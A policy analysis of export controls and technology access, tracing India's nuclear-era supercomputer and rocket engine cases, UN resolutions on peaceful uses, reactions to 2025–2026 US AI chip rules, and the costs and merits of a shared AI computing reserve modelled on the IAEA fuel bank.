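In May 1974, the month of India's nuclear test, the General Assembly adopted a declaration on a "New International Economic Order", in which developing countries called for access to modern science and technology. Their complaint was mainly that Western companies charged too much for patents and know-how. Complaints that governments refused to sell technology were at that time mostly about nuclear technology.

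The two complaints merged as suppliers formed more groups like the NSG. The Australia Group began coordinating exports of chemicals with weapons uses in 1985, and later added biological materials. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) followed in 1987. The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including computers. Export controls could now affect a factory in Brazil or Pakistan that had nothing to do with nuclear energy. The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons also promise peaceful exchange, much as Article IV does, so governments could repeat the nuclear argument almost word for word.

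### India's supercomputers

In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy American Cray supercomputers for weather forecasting and research. US officials worried that the machines would also help design nuclear weapons and missiles, or that their technology would reach the Soviet Union. After long negotiations they approved a smaller model than India had asked for. India's weather service received it in 1988, with conditions on who could use it and for what. A plan for a second Cray at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore stalled over the same worries.

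The Indian government responded by setting up a research centre, C-DAC, with three years and about 300 million rupees (roughly $20 million then) to build its own machine. C-DAC finished the PARAM 8000 in 1991. A Cray relied on one or a few very fast processors, whereas PARAM split a calculation among many ordinary ones. Its largest version could in theory perform a billion operations a second, several times the rate of the Cray India had bought. Real programs ran more slowly because programmers had to divide up the work and the processors had to wait for one another.

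PARAM's processors came from Inmos, a British company, and India could buy them without much trouble. American controls covered the finished supercomputer but not its parts. The denial therefore led India to build a team that could design such machines, probably sooner than it otherwise would have, but not to develop a processor industry. India's later supercomputers also ran on imported chips.

PARAM is a poor precedent for countries short of AI chips. C-DAC built it by linking processors together, but AI developers already link thousands of them, and the United States now controls the processors themselves.

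### India's rocket engines

The rocket engine case went much more slowly. Cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which have to stay extremely cold, and they get more thrust from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines. India needed them to launch heavy communications satellites. In January 1991 its space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy two engines, and the know-how to make more, from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The United States objected that the sale broke the MTCR's rules, and in May 1992 it sanctioned both agencies for two years. Russia yielded in 1993 and withheld the know-how, though it eventually supplied seven engines.

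India argued that cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles because crews cannot keep such missiles fuelled and ready to fire. The argument was strong, and India's own long-range missiles burn solid fuel. But Washington's wider purpose was to get Russia to follow the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) before it sold rocket technology to anyone else. Russia joined the regime in 1995.

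ISRO began developing its own engine in 1994. The first flight, in 2010, failed, and the first success came in January 2014. The denial does not explain all of those twenty years, because cryogenic engines are difficult for everyone, and in 1994 Indian police arrested the engineer leading the work on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. In the meantime, India flew the Russian engines from 2001 and paid foreign companies to launch its heaviest satellites. It still lacked the ability to do the job alone, which suppliers had meant to withhold.

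People cite both cases as proof that denial makes a country self-reliant. India did become self-reliant, after three years in one case and twenty in the other, and the difference had a lot to do with whether it could buy the critical parts elsewhere. India also had thousands of engineers and a government willing to pay them for decades. A smaller country might have gone without the technology.

India has since joined several of the groups it used to complain about: the MTCR in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018.

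### The UN resolutions on peaceful uses

In 2021 China proposed a General Assembly resolution called "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". It has brought back new versions in 2022, 2024 and 2026. Introducing the 2022 draft, its delegate said that states had paid too little attention to unreasonable restrictions on developing countries' access to technology, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*. The main points of that draft, as summarised in the United Nations' *Approving 15 Texts, First Committee Spotlights Impact of Illicit Weapons Trade*, are that the Assembly:

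- recognises an inalienable right of all states to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes
- notes with concern that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist
- prefers universal agreements, negotiated among many states, as the way to deal with proliferation
- wants control arrangements to be open to every state, and to leave alone the peaceful technology that sustainable development requires
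- urges states not to keep restrictions that are incompatible with their non-proliferation obligations.

The first point goes far beyond Article IV. The NPT right covers only nuclear energy and belongs to the treaty's parties, who made promises in return. China's text extends a similar right to all states and to technology in general, without requiring new promises in return.

The request to suppliers is milder than the language around it. A supplier that considers its controls compatible with its obligations, as the United States does, can say it already complies. The draft does not define an "undue" restriction, and it would not be binding.

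The First Committee, where the Assembly deals with disarmament, voted as follows.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 75 | 55 | 43 |
| 2022 | 88 | 54 | 31 |
| 2024 | 102 | 53 | 25 |

China gained 27 votes in three years, almost none of them from opponents, whose number fell by only two. The other 25 match a drop of 18 in abstentions and the participation of seven more governments. The opponents are mostly the United States and its allies, and they seem unwilling to change their votes.

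The committee approved the latest version at the end of October 2026, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), and the full Assembly adopted it in early December. Wan and Cao (2026), in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, quote the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who linked the resolution to AI and a widening technology gap between North and South. Guo said that many countries had voted in favour, but did not give the count, and that building a technological "iron curtain" was unpopular.

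### Why some governments voted no or abstained

New Zealand voted against the 2022 draft because it does not support initiatives that undermine export control regimes. The Philippines, a developing country, abstained, and its delegate said that export control regimes make peaceful cooperation possible and that existing bodies such as the IAEA could host any dialogue. India also abstained, warning against undue tinkering with the ways states already cooperate on science. Twenty years earlier India would have been an obvious supporter, but by 2022 it belonged to three of the four supplier groups, and China was the main obstacle to its joining the fourth, the NSG.

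In a joint statement on a separate Indian resolution about science and disarmament, France, Britain and the United States said that only a limited number of treaties contain rights to peaceful exchange, and that states must exercise those rights in line with their obligations. On this view, there is no general legal right to technology that an exporter could violate.

Opponents can also point to China's own export controls. China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023 and added several rare earths in 2025. Like the United States, it cites national security.

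Supporters had stronger arguments on the facts than on the law. Suppliers often say that export controls affect less than 1 percent of world trade. In the 2024 debate, China's delegate replied that this small share could well be cutting-edge equipment, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. That is a fair reply, because lacking one cheap part can delay an expensive factory, and a share of trade by value does not measure this effect. At the same meeting, Pakistan complained about "discriminatory exceptions for political and strategic interests", presumably meaning the NSG's exemption for India. Selling more to India would worsen the unequal treatment that Pakistan was complaining about.

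China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it took the 2024 draft's complaint about undue and increasing restrictions from summit documents of the G77 and the Non-Aligned Movement. Indonesia voted for the 2022 text and explained its vote by citing the importance of peaceful cooperation to developing countries' economies.

### Statements on access to AI

At its Havana summit in September 2023, the G77 turned from nuclear and military technology to digital technology and rejected "technological monopolies". In a July 2025 statement on AI, the leaders of BRICS, a group founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China that has since grown to include Indonesia and the UAE, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and for fairer access for developing countries. The host, Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that AI should not become the privilege of a few countries. However,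 restrictions differ among BRICS members, and the UAE's government now gets American chips without a licence.

On 25 November 2026 another Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Its drafters say that AI should not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies and call for wider access for developing countries, Aleshin (2026) reports for Russian state media in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*. The objections were largely about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks there had properly begun, and the United States thought it favoured particular technologies, according to *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026).

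Cuba told the committee that developing countries needed a meaningful role both in using AI and in setting its rules. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part in the UN's next global dialogue on AI. Even when invited, a government with three diplomats covering all of technology policy can be shut out of rule-making by the cost of plane tickets, without any supplier intending to exclude it.

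### Reactions to the tiers of January 2025

The sharpest official protest against the American chip tiers came from Europe. On the day the rule came out, two EU commissioners said that the Union was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They objected to the unequal treatment of member states, since Poland and Portugal faced limits that Germany did not.

India and Malaysia mostly sought better terms. In February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed in a joint statement to cooperate on access to AI processors. The following month, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States had asked his country to track every shipment of Nvidia chips. In July, after Washington dropped the tiers, Malaysia began requiring a permit to re-export American AI chips.

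Both governments could do this even if they thought the tiers were unfair. The rule was unilateral and the new administration was already reconsidering it, so a private request was more likely to succeed than a speech in New York. Brazil's public complaints, like Lula's remark at the BRICS summit, were about the concentration of AI in general.

### Reactions to the licences of November 2026

The November 2026 licence rule followed reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials raided the company's Indonesian subsidiary and found server racks with the processors missing. This made it awkward for the governments concerned to protest against the rule.

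Singapore's spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said that it does not condone companies using their link with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The government was asking US authorities for details and asking local companies about the likely effects.

Thailand went furthest in accepting the rule's purpose. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared for the rule and would examine data centres more closely. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods", she told CNBC. However, The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that the exemptions could give American cloud firms an advantage over other operators in Thailand.

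Ang reports that Indonesia was still studying the rule and asking companies how it might affect their business. Malaysia said that data centres must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Three days before the rule came out, its trade ministry had announced checks on whether imported chips had been re-exported. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for clearer guidance and support for companies dealing with the licences, which did not challenge the rule itself.

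The Brazilian press asked why the country was on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) noted that the American text groups Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs without explaining why. It suggested that the reason was probably a data centre planned at the port of Pecém for the Chinese-owned app TikTok.

None of the four Asian governments said that Washington had no right to make the rule, but they have a lot to lose from a quarrel. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and the United States has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), the rule also mainly hurts Chinese companies that train their models in Southeast Asian data centres. The governments' three weeks of careful statements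 are therefore poor evidence of the rule's legitimacy, because governments that resented the rule but wanted their licences approved could have made the same statements as governments that agreed with it.

The same government can easily do both. Indonesia risks little by voting for a Chinese resolution, and the vote puts its principle on record alongside a hundred other governments, but it is alone and has something to lose when it deals with Washington about its own data centres.

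### What actually keeps poor countries short of chips

The strongest objection to complaints of technology denial is that export licences are a minor obstacle for most of the countries said to be denied technology. As of December 2026, most developing countries need no American licence for ordinary purchases of AI chips. The five that do need one have about 600 million people in total, and none is among the world's poorest.

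Figures on where AI computing is located support this. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found in 2025 that the big public cloud companies offered AI computing from data centres in just over thirty countries. The same year, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. These shares are uncertain because Epoch's data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of all such capacity, but no plausible correction would put much of it in Africa or South Asia. Computing was this concentrated even though Kenya, Peru and Bangladesh had always been free to import the chips.

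Even the 2025 tiers would have left most of them plenty of room. The limit for buyers without special approval was about 50,000 H200 chips per country. At $30,000 each, these would cost $1.5 billion. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, and the servers and cooling around it roughly double that, so the full allocation would need

50,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 70 megawatts

Rwanda's economy produced about $14 billion in 2024, and the country had some 400 megawatts of generating capacity. To use its full allocation of processors, Rwanda would have needed a tenth of a year's national income and more than a sixth of its power stations' output. Cassava Technologies, which is building one of Africa's largest AI computing networks, announced plans in 2025 for about 12,000 processors across five countries, a quarter of the allocation for a single country.

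Many people also lack the necessary skills, internet access or electricity. The UN's telecommunications agency counted 2.2 billion people without internet access in 2025, and around 600 million Africans have no electricity at home. A grid connection would help these people far more than a change to American export law. Studies of why nuclear power programmes fail also suggest that export controls are not the main obstacle.

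The objection is much weaker for the larger developing economies. By late 2025, India's government had made about 38,000 processors available to its researchers and start-ups, not far below the limit for buyers without approval. Companies now plan one-gigawatt data centres in India. Each would hold about 700,000 H200s by the arithmetic above, so the tiers would have blocked it without special approval.

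### Status and future options

Defenders of the complaint reply that a limit can do harm before anyone reaches it. Suppose an Indonesian company plans to spend $500 million on a building and its power supply before applying for a licence. If the building has no other use and there is a one-in-ten chance that the licence never comes, the company has to budget for an expected loss of $50 million that an American competitor across the road does not face. The Indonesian company may therefore never apply, and its decision would not appear in any record of refusals. It could probably find another tenant for the building, so $50 million is a high estimate, but lenders worry about even small risks of this kind.

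ISRO spent twenty years on its cryogenic engine, which suggests that a government can't wait until it needs a technology to start learning it. A country with no use for 50,000 chips today may want 500,000 in ten years, and by then the rules will be fixed and its engineers will have gone to work elsewhere. Several governments without enrichment plants refused to give up the right to build them for the same reason.

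When the United States lists Brazil as a diversion risk or puts India in a lower tier than New Zealand, it states publicly how far it trusts them. Officials in those countries object to this lower status whether or not it reduces the number of chips they can buy, so supply figures don't answer their complaint. A low ranking in one rule can also become the reason for a low ranking in the next, though suppliers sometimes dismiss the objection as pride.

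The argument from future options is strong for perhaps twenty or thirty countries that have the money and electricity to build large data centres within a decade. It is weak for Rwanda or Malawi, where a government that blames foreign licences for its lack of computing is probably avoiding harder questions about its own grid and universities. Those countries still have a sound complaint about rule-making, because they will live with AI systems that others build and regulate, however few chips they buy. More chips would not address that complaint. Funding delegates and requiring BIS to consult foreign governments before it issues a rule would begin to address it, and would cost far less than a data centre.

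## Offers of AI access and the idea of a shared computing reserve

A government without its own AI chips has several offers of help in late 2026. Most don't require the government to accept restrictions in return, so they are trade or aid rather than access bargains, by the definition used for nuclear deals. The main exception is an agreement between the United States and Qatar. Some researchers want to copy more of the nuclear arrangement, and one way to do so would be a shared reserve of computing modelled on the IAEA's fuel bank.

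| Offer | What a recipient can get | Restriction in return |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Complete AI systems to buy, with official American help | None from the programme itself |
| Pax Silica | Help with buying American AI, and some project money | A loose promise to protect sensitive technology |
| US agreement with Qatar | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Security rules and customer checks, with American monitoring |
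| United Nations | Training, and computing if donors pay for it | None |
| New Delhi summit | Shared tools and a voluntary charter | None |
| China | Courses, free models, and a seat in a proposed organisation | None |

### American systems from a menu

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the terms. A group of companies must offer hardware, data services, AI models, security and applications together, so that a buyer such as a health ministry could order a complete working system. American content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. No company from China or another "country of concern" may take part, even as the local installer.

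Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups, led by 19 companies. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reported that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that chosen packages get faster export reviews and referrals for federal loans. But the department guarantees neither a licence nor a loan, and IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out that selection is not an export contract. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for help with single deals. The programme has so far produced a list of approved sellers, and it is too new to judge by deliveries.

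The programme imposes conditions on those sellers but not on buyers, though a buyer may still need a chip licence with its own conditions. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, which the United States can pursue without asking buyers to restrain themselves. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway.

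Foreign companies have a limited role. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* objected that they seemed unable to join the selling groups, which made the offer less attractive abroad. The April terms let foreign firms join, and in exceptional cases one can supply the main hardware or the AI model, but only for its home market. An Indian developer could therefore supply the model in a package for India but not in one for Kenya.

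### Pax Silica

The United States formed Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. The group's founding declaration is reproduced in the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In it, the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Six nuclear suppliers also used "endeavor" in 2006 to describe how they would treat fuel exports in an emergency, and it committed them to very little. The Pax Silica signatories also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" for protecting sensitive technology, which leaves each government's policies unchanged.

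By June 2026 the group had 24 members, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). Ten governments, including India, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they defined the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, called for stronger enforcement of national controls, and proposed five working groups. The declaration is political and creates no treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

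Less money has followed than the announcements suggest. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish that any of it had been appropriated or spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but the outlet had found no confirmed recipient by mid-November. The system would check shipping records, flag risky shipments and speed up trusted ones. This may well help Panama's ports, but it would also help the United States find smuggled chips, so the offer is closer to paying for enforcement than to giving Panama access to computing.

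Membership has not protected signatories from export controls. The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration, BIS filed the rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips there. The United States was thus treating a country it had called a "trusted partner" as a diversion risk. In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

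### Qatar's chips

The agreement with Qatar is much more specific. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Qatar's national AI company can have up to 100,000, and American companies can install up to 200,000 in data centres they operate in Qatar. The deal sets requirements for physical access, remote access and customer screening, and BIS will monitor whether Qatar's data centres meet them.

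This is an access bargain with a stated quantity and end date. The quantity is six times the basic allocation of 50,000 H200s that BIS proposed for Qatar in 2025, though the announcement does not specify which chips count. The inspector works for the supplier, whereas nuclear inspections are carried out by the IAEA, whose board the buyers help elect.

The deal also follows an economic partnership of at least $1.2 trillion that includes Qatari investment in the United States. A poor country could accept all the security rules and still have nothing comparable to offer. That limits how far other governments can treat Qatar's terms as a precedent.

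### The UN, New Delhi and Beijing

UN bodies offer broader access but have far less money behind it. In 2024, the advisory body that counted 118 countries outside the main AI governance initiatives proposed a global fund to pay for, among other things, shared computing for developers who have none in their own countries. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, to cover skills and data as well as computing. The money would have to come from voluntary contributions, as it does for the IAEA's technical cooperation. Zambia complained in November that nobody had secured even the funds for attending the next UN dialogue, which suggests that donors are not eager to contribute.

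Around ninety countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration. They took note of a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI and a platform for sharing applications that have worked elsewhere. Several AI companies promised to publish aggregate data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. These measures are useful to developing countries, but they did not entitle any government to computing power, and no government accepted restrictions in exchange for it.

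India's domestic programme has delivered more than the declaration. It rents about 38,000 processors to local researchers and start-ups at a subsidised price of roughly 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The programme shows that a public body can buy chips in bulk and share them out, at least within one country.

In July 2024, China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. It followed this with a plan that promised ten training courses for developing countries by the end of 2025. In July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. Beijing presents the organisation as open to every country and has not made membership depend on export controls or limits to AI development.

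China's most valuable offer is probably its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government that has a copy keeps it even if it later quarrels with Beijing. This makes access harder for the supplier to withdraw than access to anything the United States sells over the internet. Running the models still requires chips, though, and Chinese chip makers have had few to spare for export.

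### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, proposed a real exchange in the essay *Chips for Peace* (2024). The title refers to Eisenhower's speech. Member states would make three commitments:

- to regulate the development and use of the most advanced AI at home, so as to reduce dangers to public safety and international security
- to share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out
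- to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, for example by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing.

The United States and its allies could start such a club because they control most of the chip supply chain. Members would get help and access, and in return they would have to regulate their own developers and help deny chips to others. It is easy to check that a country has passed a safety law, but checking that nobody there is secretly training a dangerous model would require inspections of data centres, which no international body has the power or staff to carry out.

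Current American policy has moved away from the first commitment. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) and IANS report that thirty-five governments have endorsed a Pax Silica statement favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. Qatar's promises cover who can access the chips, but none made public sets safety requirements for the models run on them. The restraint that the United States asks of some buyers therefore does more to protect its technology than to protect people from AI.

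O'Keefe's club would also face the old complaint about exclusion, because its founders would write the safety rules before other countries joined. The founders could reduce this problem by giving recipients votes before the rules were settled, as the IAEA's Statute did and the Nuclear Suppliers Group never has.

### Three things to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, describes three ways rich countries and companies could share the benefits of AI, but does not recommend one. They could share the resources for making AI, such as computing and data, widen access to finished AI systems, or pass on part of the money that AI earns. Supporters of sharing have different goals, including economic growth in poorer countries, more technological independence, and partners for agreements on AI safety.

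Those aims can conflict. Cheap access to an American model could help a Kenyan clinic this year without making Kenya more independent. A gift of chips and training would make Kenya more independent, and therefore more able to do things the donor dislikes. Money leaves the recipient free to choose, but the recipient may decide, perhaps sensibly, to spend it on roads rather than AI.

The nuclear studies by Miller and Fuhrmann suggest that dependence on foreign supply restrains a country more than shared know-how does. If AI is similar, renting out models would give a supplier more influence than giving away chips. Renting would also make use easier to verify, because the owner of a rented model can see how people use it, whereas a donor of chips would have to inspect the recipient's data centre.

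### How far chips resemble fuel

A chip keeps working after supplies are cut off, unlike a reactor without fresh fuel, but it loses value quickly. If the computing that a dollar buys grows by a third each year, four-year-old chips provide less than a third of the computing that the same money would then buy. Uranium hexafluoride can be stored in a Kazakh warehouse for decades and remain usable, but idle chips would waste money from the first day, so a computing reserve would have to run all the time.

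The closest equivalent to nuclear fuel in AI is rented service, which a supplier can stop in minutes. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara had gone to court. A hospital or tax office that relies on a rented model could be cut off in the same way, and it can't stockpile a year's supply of answers in advance. A computing reserve could plausibly insure against this kind of interruption.

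Demand is harder to plan for. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs a fixed amount of fuel, about 20 tonnes a year, so the IAEA could work out how long three reloads would keep one running. Nobody can say how much computing a country needs. Suppose one chip running a mid-sized model produces 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second and is busy half the time. It then produces about 86 million a day, enough for 8,600 people who each use 10,000. If those people hand their work to AI agents that each use 5 million tokens a day, the same chip supports only 17 agents. The managers of a reserve would therefore have to ration computing from the start and decide whose work mattered most.

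Chips are also easier to misuse than LEU. A country that takes LEU from the bank still needs centrifuges to make bomb material, and inspectors look for those, whereas chips supplied to run a chatbot can train a model once different software is loaded. Training a large model needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them, so a supplier can make it harder by selling small, separate clusters. But in much of today's training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and the chips' activity during those attempts looks a lot like running the model for users.

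Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check how chips are used. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are running, and developers would keep records of their training. Inspectors would then rerun small parts of the training to see whether the records matched the snapshots. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule takes a simpler approach, requiring data centres to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. The rule distinguishes between uses by exempting systems that recommend products or videos, but it checks how chips are used through paperwork rather than by examining them.

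A shared reserve has one safety advantage over the fuel bank, however, because its operator could refuse a job or stop it halfway. The IAEA has to ship its uranium to the customer, but a computing reserve could keep every chip in its own building and let customers send in their work.

The two cases differ most in law. Under the NPT, nearly every possible customer of the fuel bank already had a right to peaceful nuclear energy and had accepted inspection, so the IAEA could judge eligibility from reports it already wrote. AI has no agreed list of forbidden activities, no right that a refused customer could cite, and no inspectorate whose findings could settle a dispute. A computing reserve could at least set conditions for work done on its own machines, much as the IAEA's early safeguards covered only the projects it assisted.

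### What the fuel bank's money would buy

The IAEA bank's donors gave about $150 million. Prices for AI chips vary with the size of the order, so assume $50,000 for a leading chip of 2026 with its share of the server and network, and 2 kilowatts of power for each, including cooling. A building with its electrical and cooling equipment costs perhaps $11 million per megawatt, or $22,000 for each chip. Then

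150,000,000 ÷ (50,000 + 22,000) ≈ 2,080 chips

A one-gigawatt data centre, the size that companies now plan in India and elsewhere, has power for

1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 = 500,000 chips

The reserve would be about 0.4 percent the size of that one site. If a government lent it a building, the reserve could buy 3,000 chips and reach 0.6 percent. The fuel bank is also small, but its three reloads are nearly 1 percent of what all the world's reactors use in a year. Even if the entire $3 billion that Guterres asked for went to the reserve, it would buy only about 42,000 chips, or 8 percent of one large data centre.

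The chips would also need replacing. The bank's money should last 17 years, from 2019 to 2036. Over the same period, a reserve that bought new chips every five years would need four sets, including the first, at over $100 million each. The sums above also exclude electricity and staff.

Under the token assumptions above, two thousand chips could still serve about 17 million light users of a mid-sized model. They could also be used for training. If each chip can perform 2.25 quadrillion operations a second and 40 percent of that capacity is used, they would need about four months to match the computing that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. They would need about 21 months to reach the 10^26 operations at which the abandoned 2025 rule would have controlled a model's weights. The reserve would therefore be tiny by the industry's standards but large enough that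 its managers would have to monitor what people ran on it.

### The case for a reserve

The best economic argument for a shared reserve is that it pools demand. Suppose twenty countries each need 400 chips in their busiest week and 60 in an average one. If each bought enough for its own peak, they would buy 8,000 in total. Their combined average is 1,200, so a shared 2,000 would cover most weeks as long as the peaks didn't coincide. A small country would also avoid running its own data centre, for which it may lack the engineers and the electricity.

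A reserve could do this and still keep capacity for emergencies. In normal times it would sell computing time to researchers at a low price, on the condition that they might lose it at short notice. If a supplier then cut off AI access for a country's hospitals or payment system for political reasons, the reserve would pause the research and run an open-weight model for these essential services, though perhaps at lower quality, until the country found another supplier.

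A shared reserve would also do better than American export rules on most of the tests applied earlier. Even if the reserve were small, its managers could publish their conditions, treat countries with the same record alike, and answer to a board on which users had votes. Developing countries have complained about having no say as well as no chips, and a seat on such a board would address a small part of the first complaint.

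### The case against it

The simplest objection to a shared reserve is that anyone can rent computing. Most developing countries need no American licence to buy chips, and renting them is even less restricted. At $3 an hour, $150 million would rent 50 million chip-hours, with no building to construct or old chips to replace. The reserve's 2,080 chips could supply about 91 million hours over five years if they ran continuously, so they would have to be in use 55 percent of the time to match that. Including another $8 million a year for electricity and staff raises the figure to 70 percent. A national laboratory might manage this, but an international body with twenty governments disagreeing over priorities might not. Vouchers for renting would be quicker to set up, but they would not help a country that cloud companies were required to cut off.

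The reserve would also depend on the leading supplier. Its best chips would be American designs, and BIS could ask for conditions on who used them. The November rule's licence requirement for data centres that serve companies from arms-embargoed countries could also apply to it. Those countries include China, but also the Democratic Republic of Congo, Somalia and South Sudan, which a reserve would presumably be meant to help. The IAEA's staff resisted similar conditions on the fuel bank's uranium, but they could choose among sellers in several countries. A reserve could use Chinese chips instead, but they would perform worse, and choosing them would probably lose it some American goodwill.

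Another objection concerns safety. Unless the managers inspect every job closely, they can't tell whether a customer is training a model to find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems, but governments will not want to send tax records or medical data if the managers will read them. Cloud companies already have this problem, but the reserve's managers would also have to justify each refusal to a board of governments.

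More fundamentally, a reserve seems a weak way to win acceptance of chip controls from the excluded states whose cooperation suppliers most want. These include India, Brazil and the UAE, which can host large data centres or stop chips from passing through. Two thousand shared chips would make almost no difference to them. Malawi would benefit greatly, but it has hardly any chips to misuse or divert, so it has very little to offer in return.
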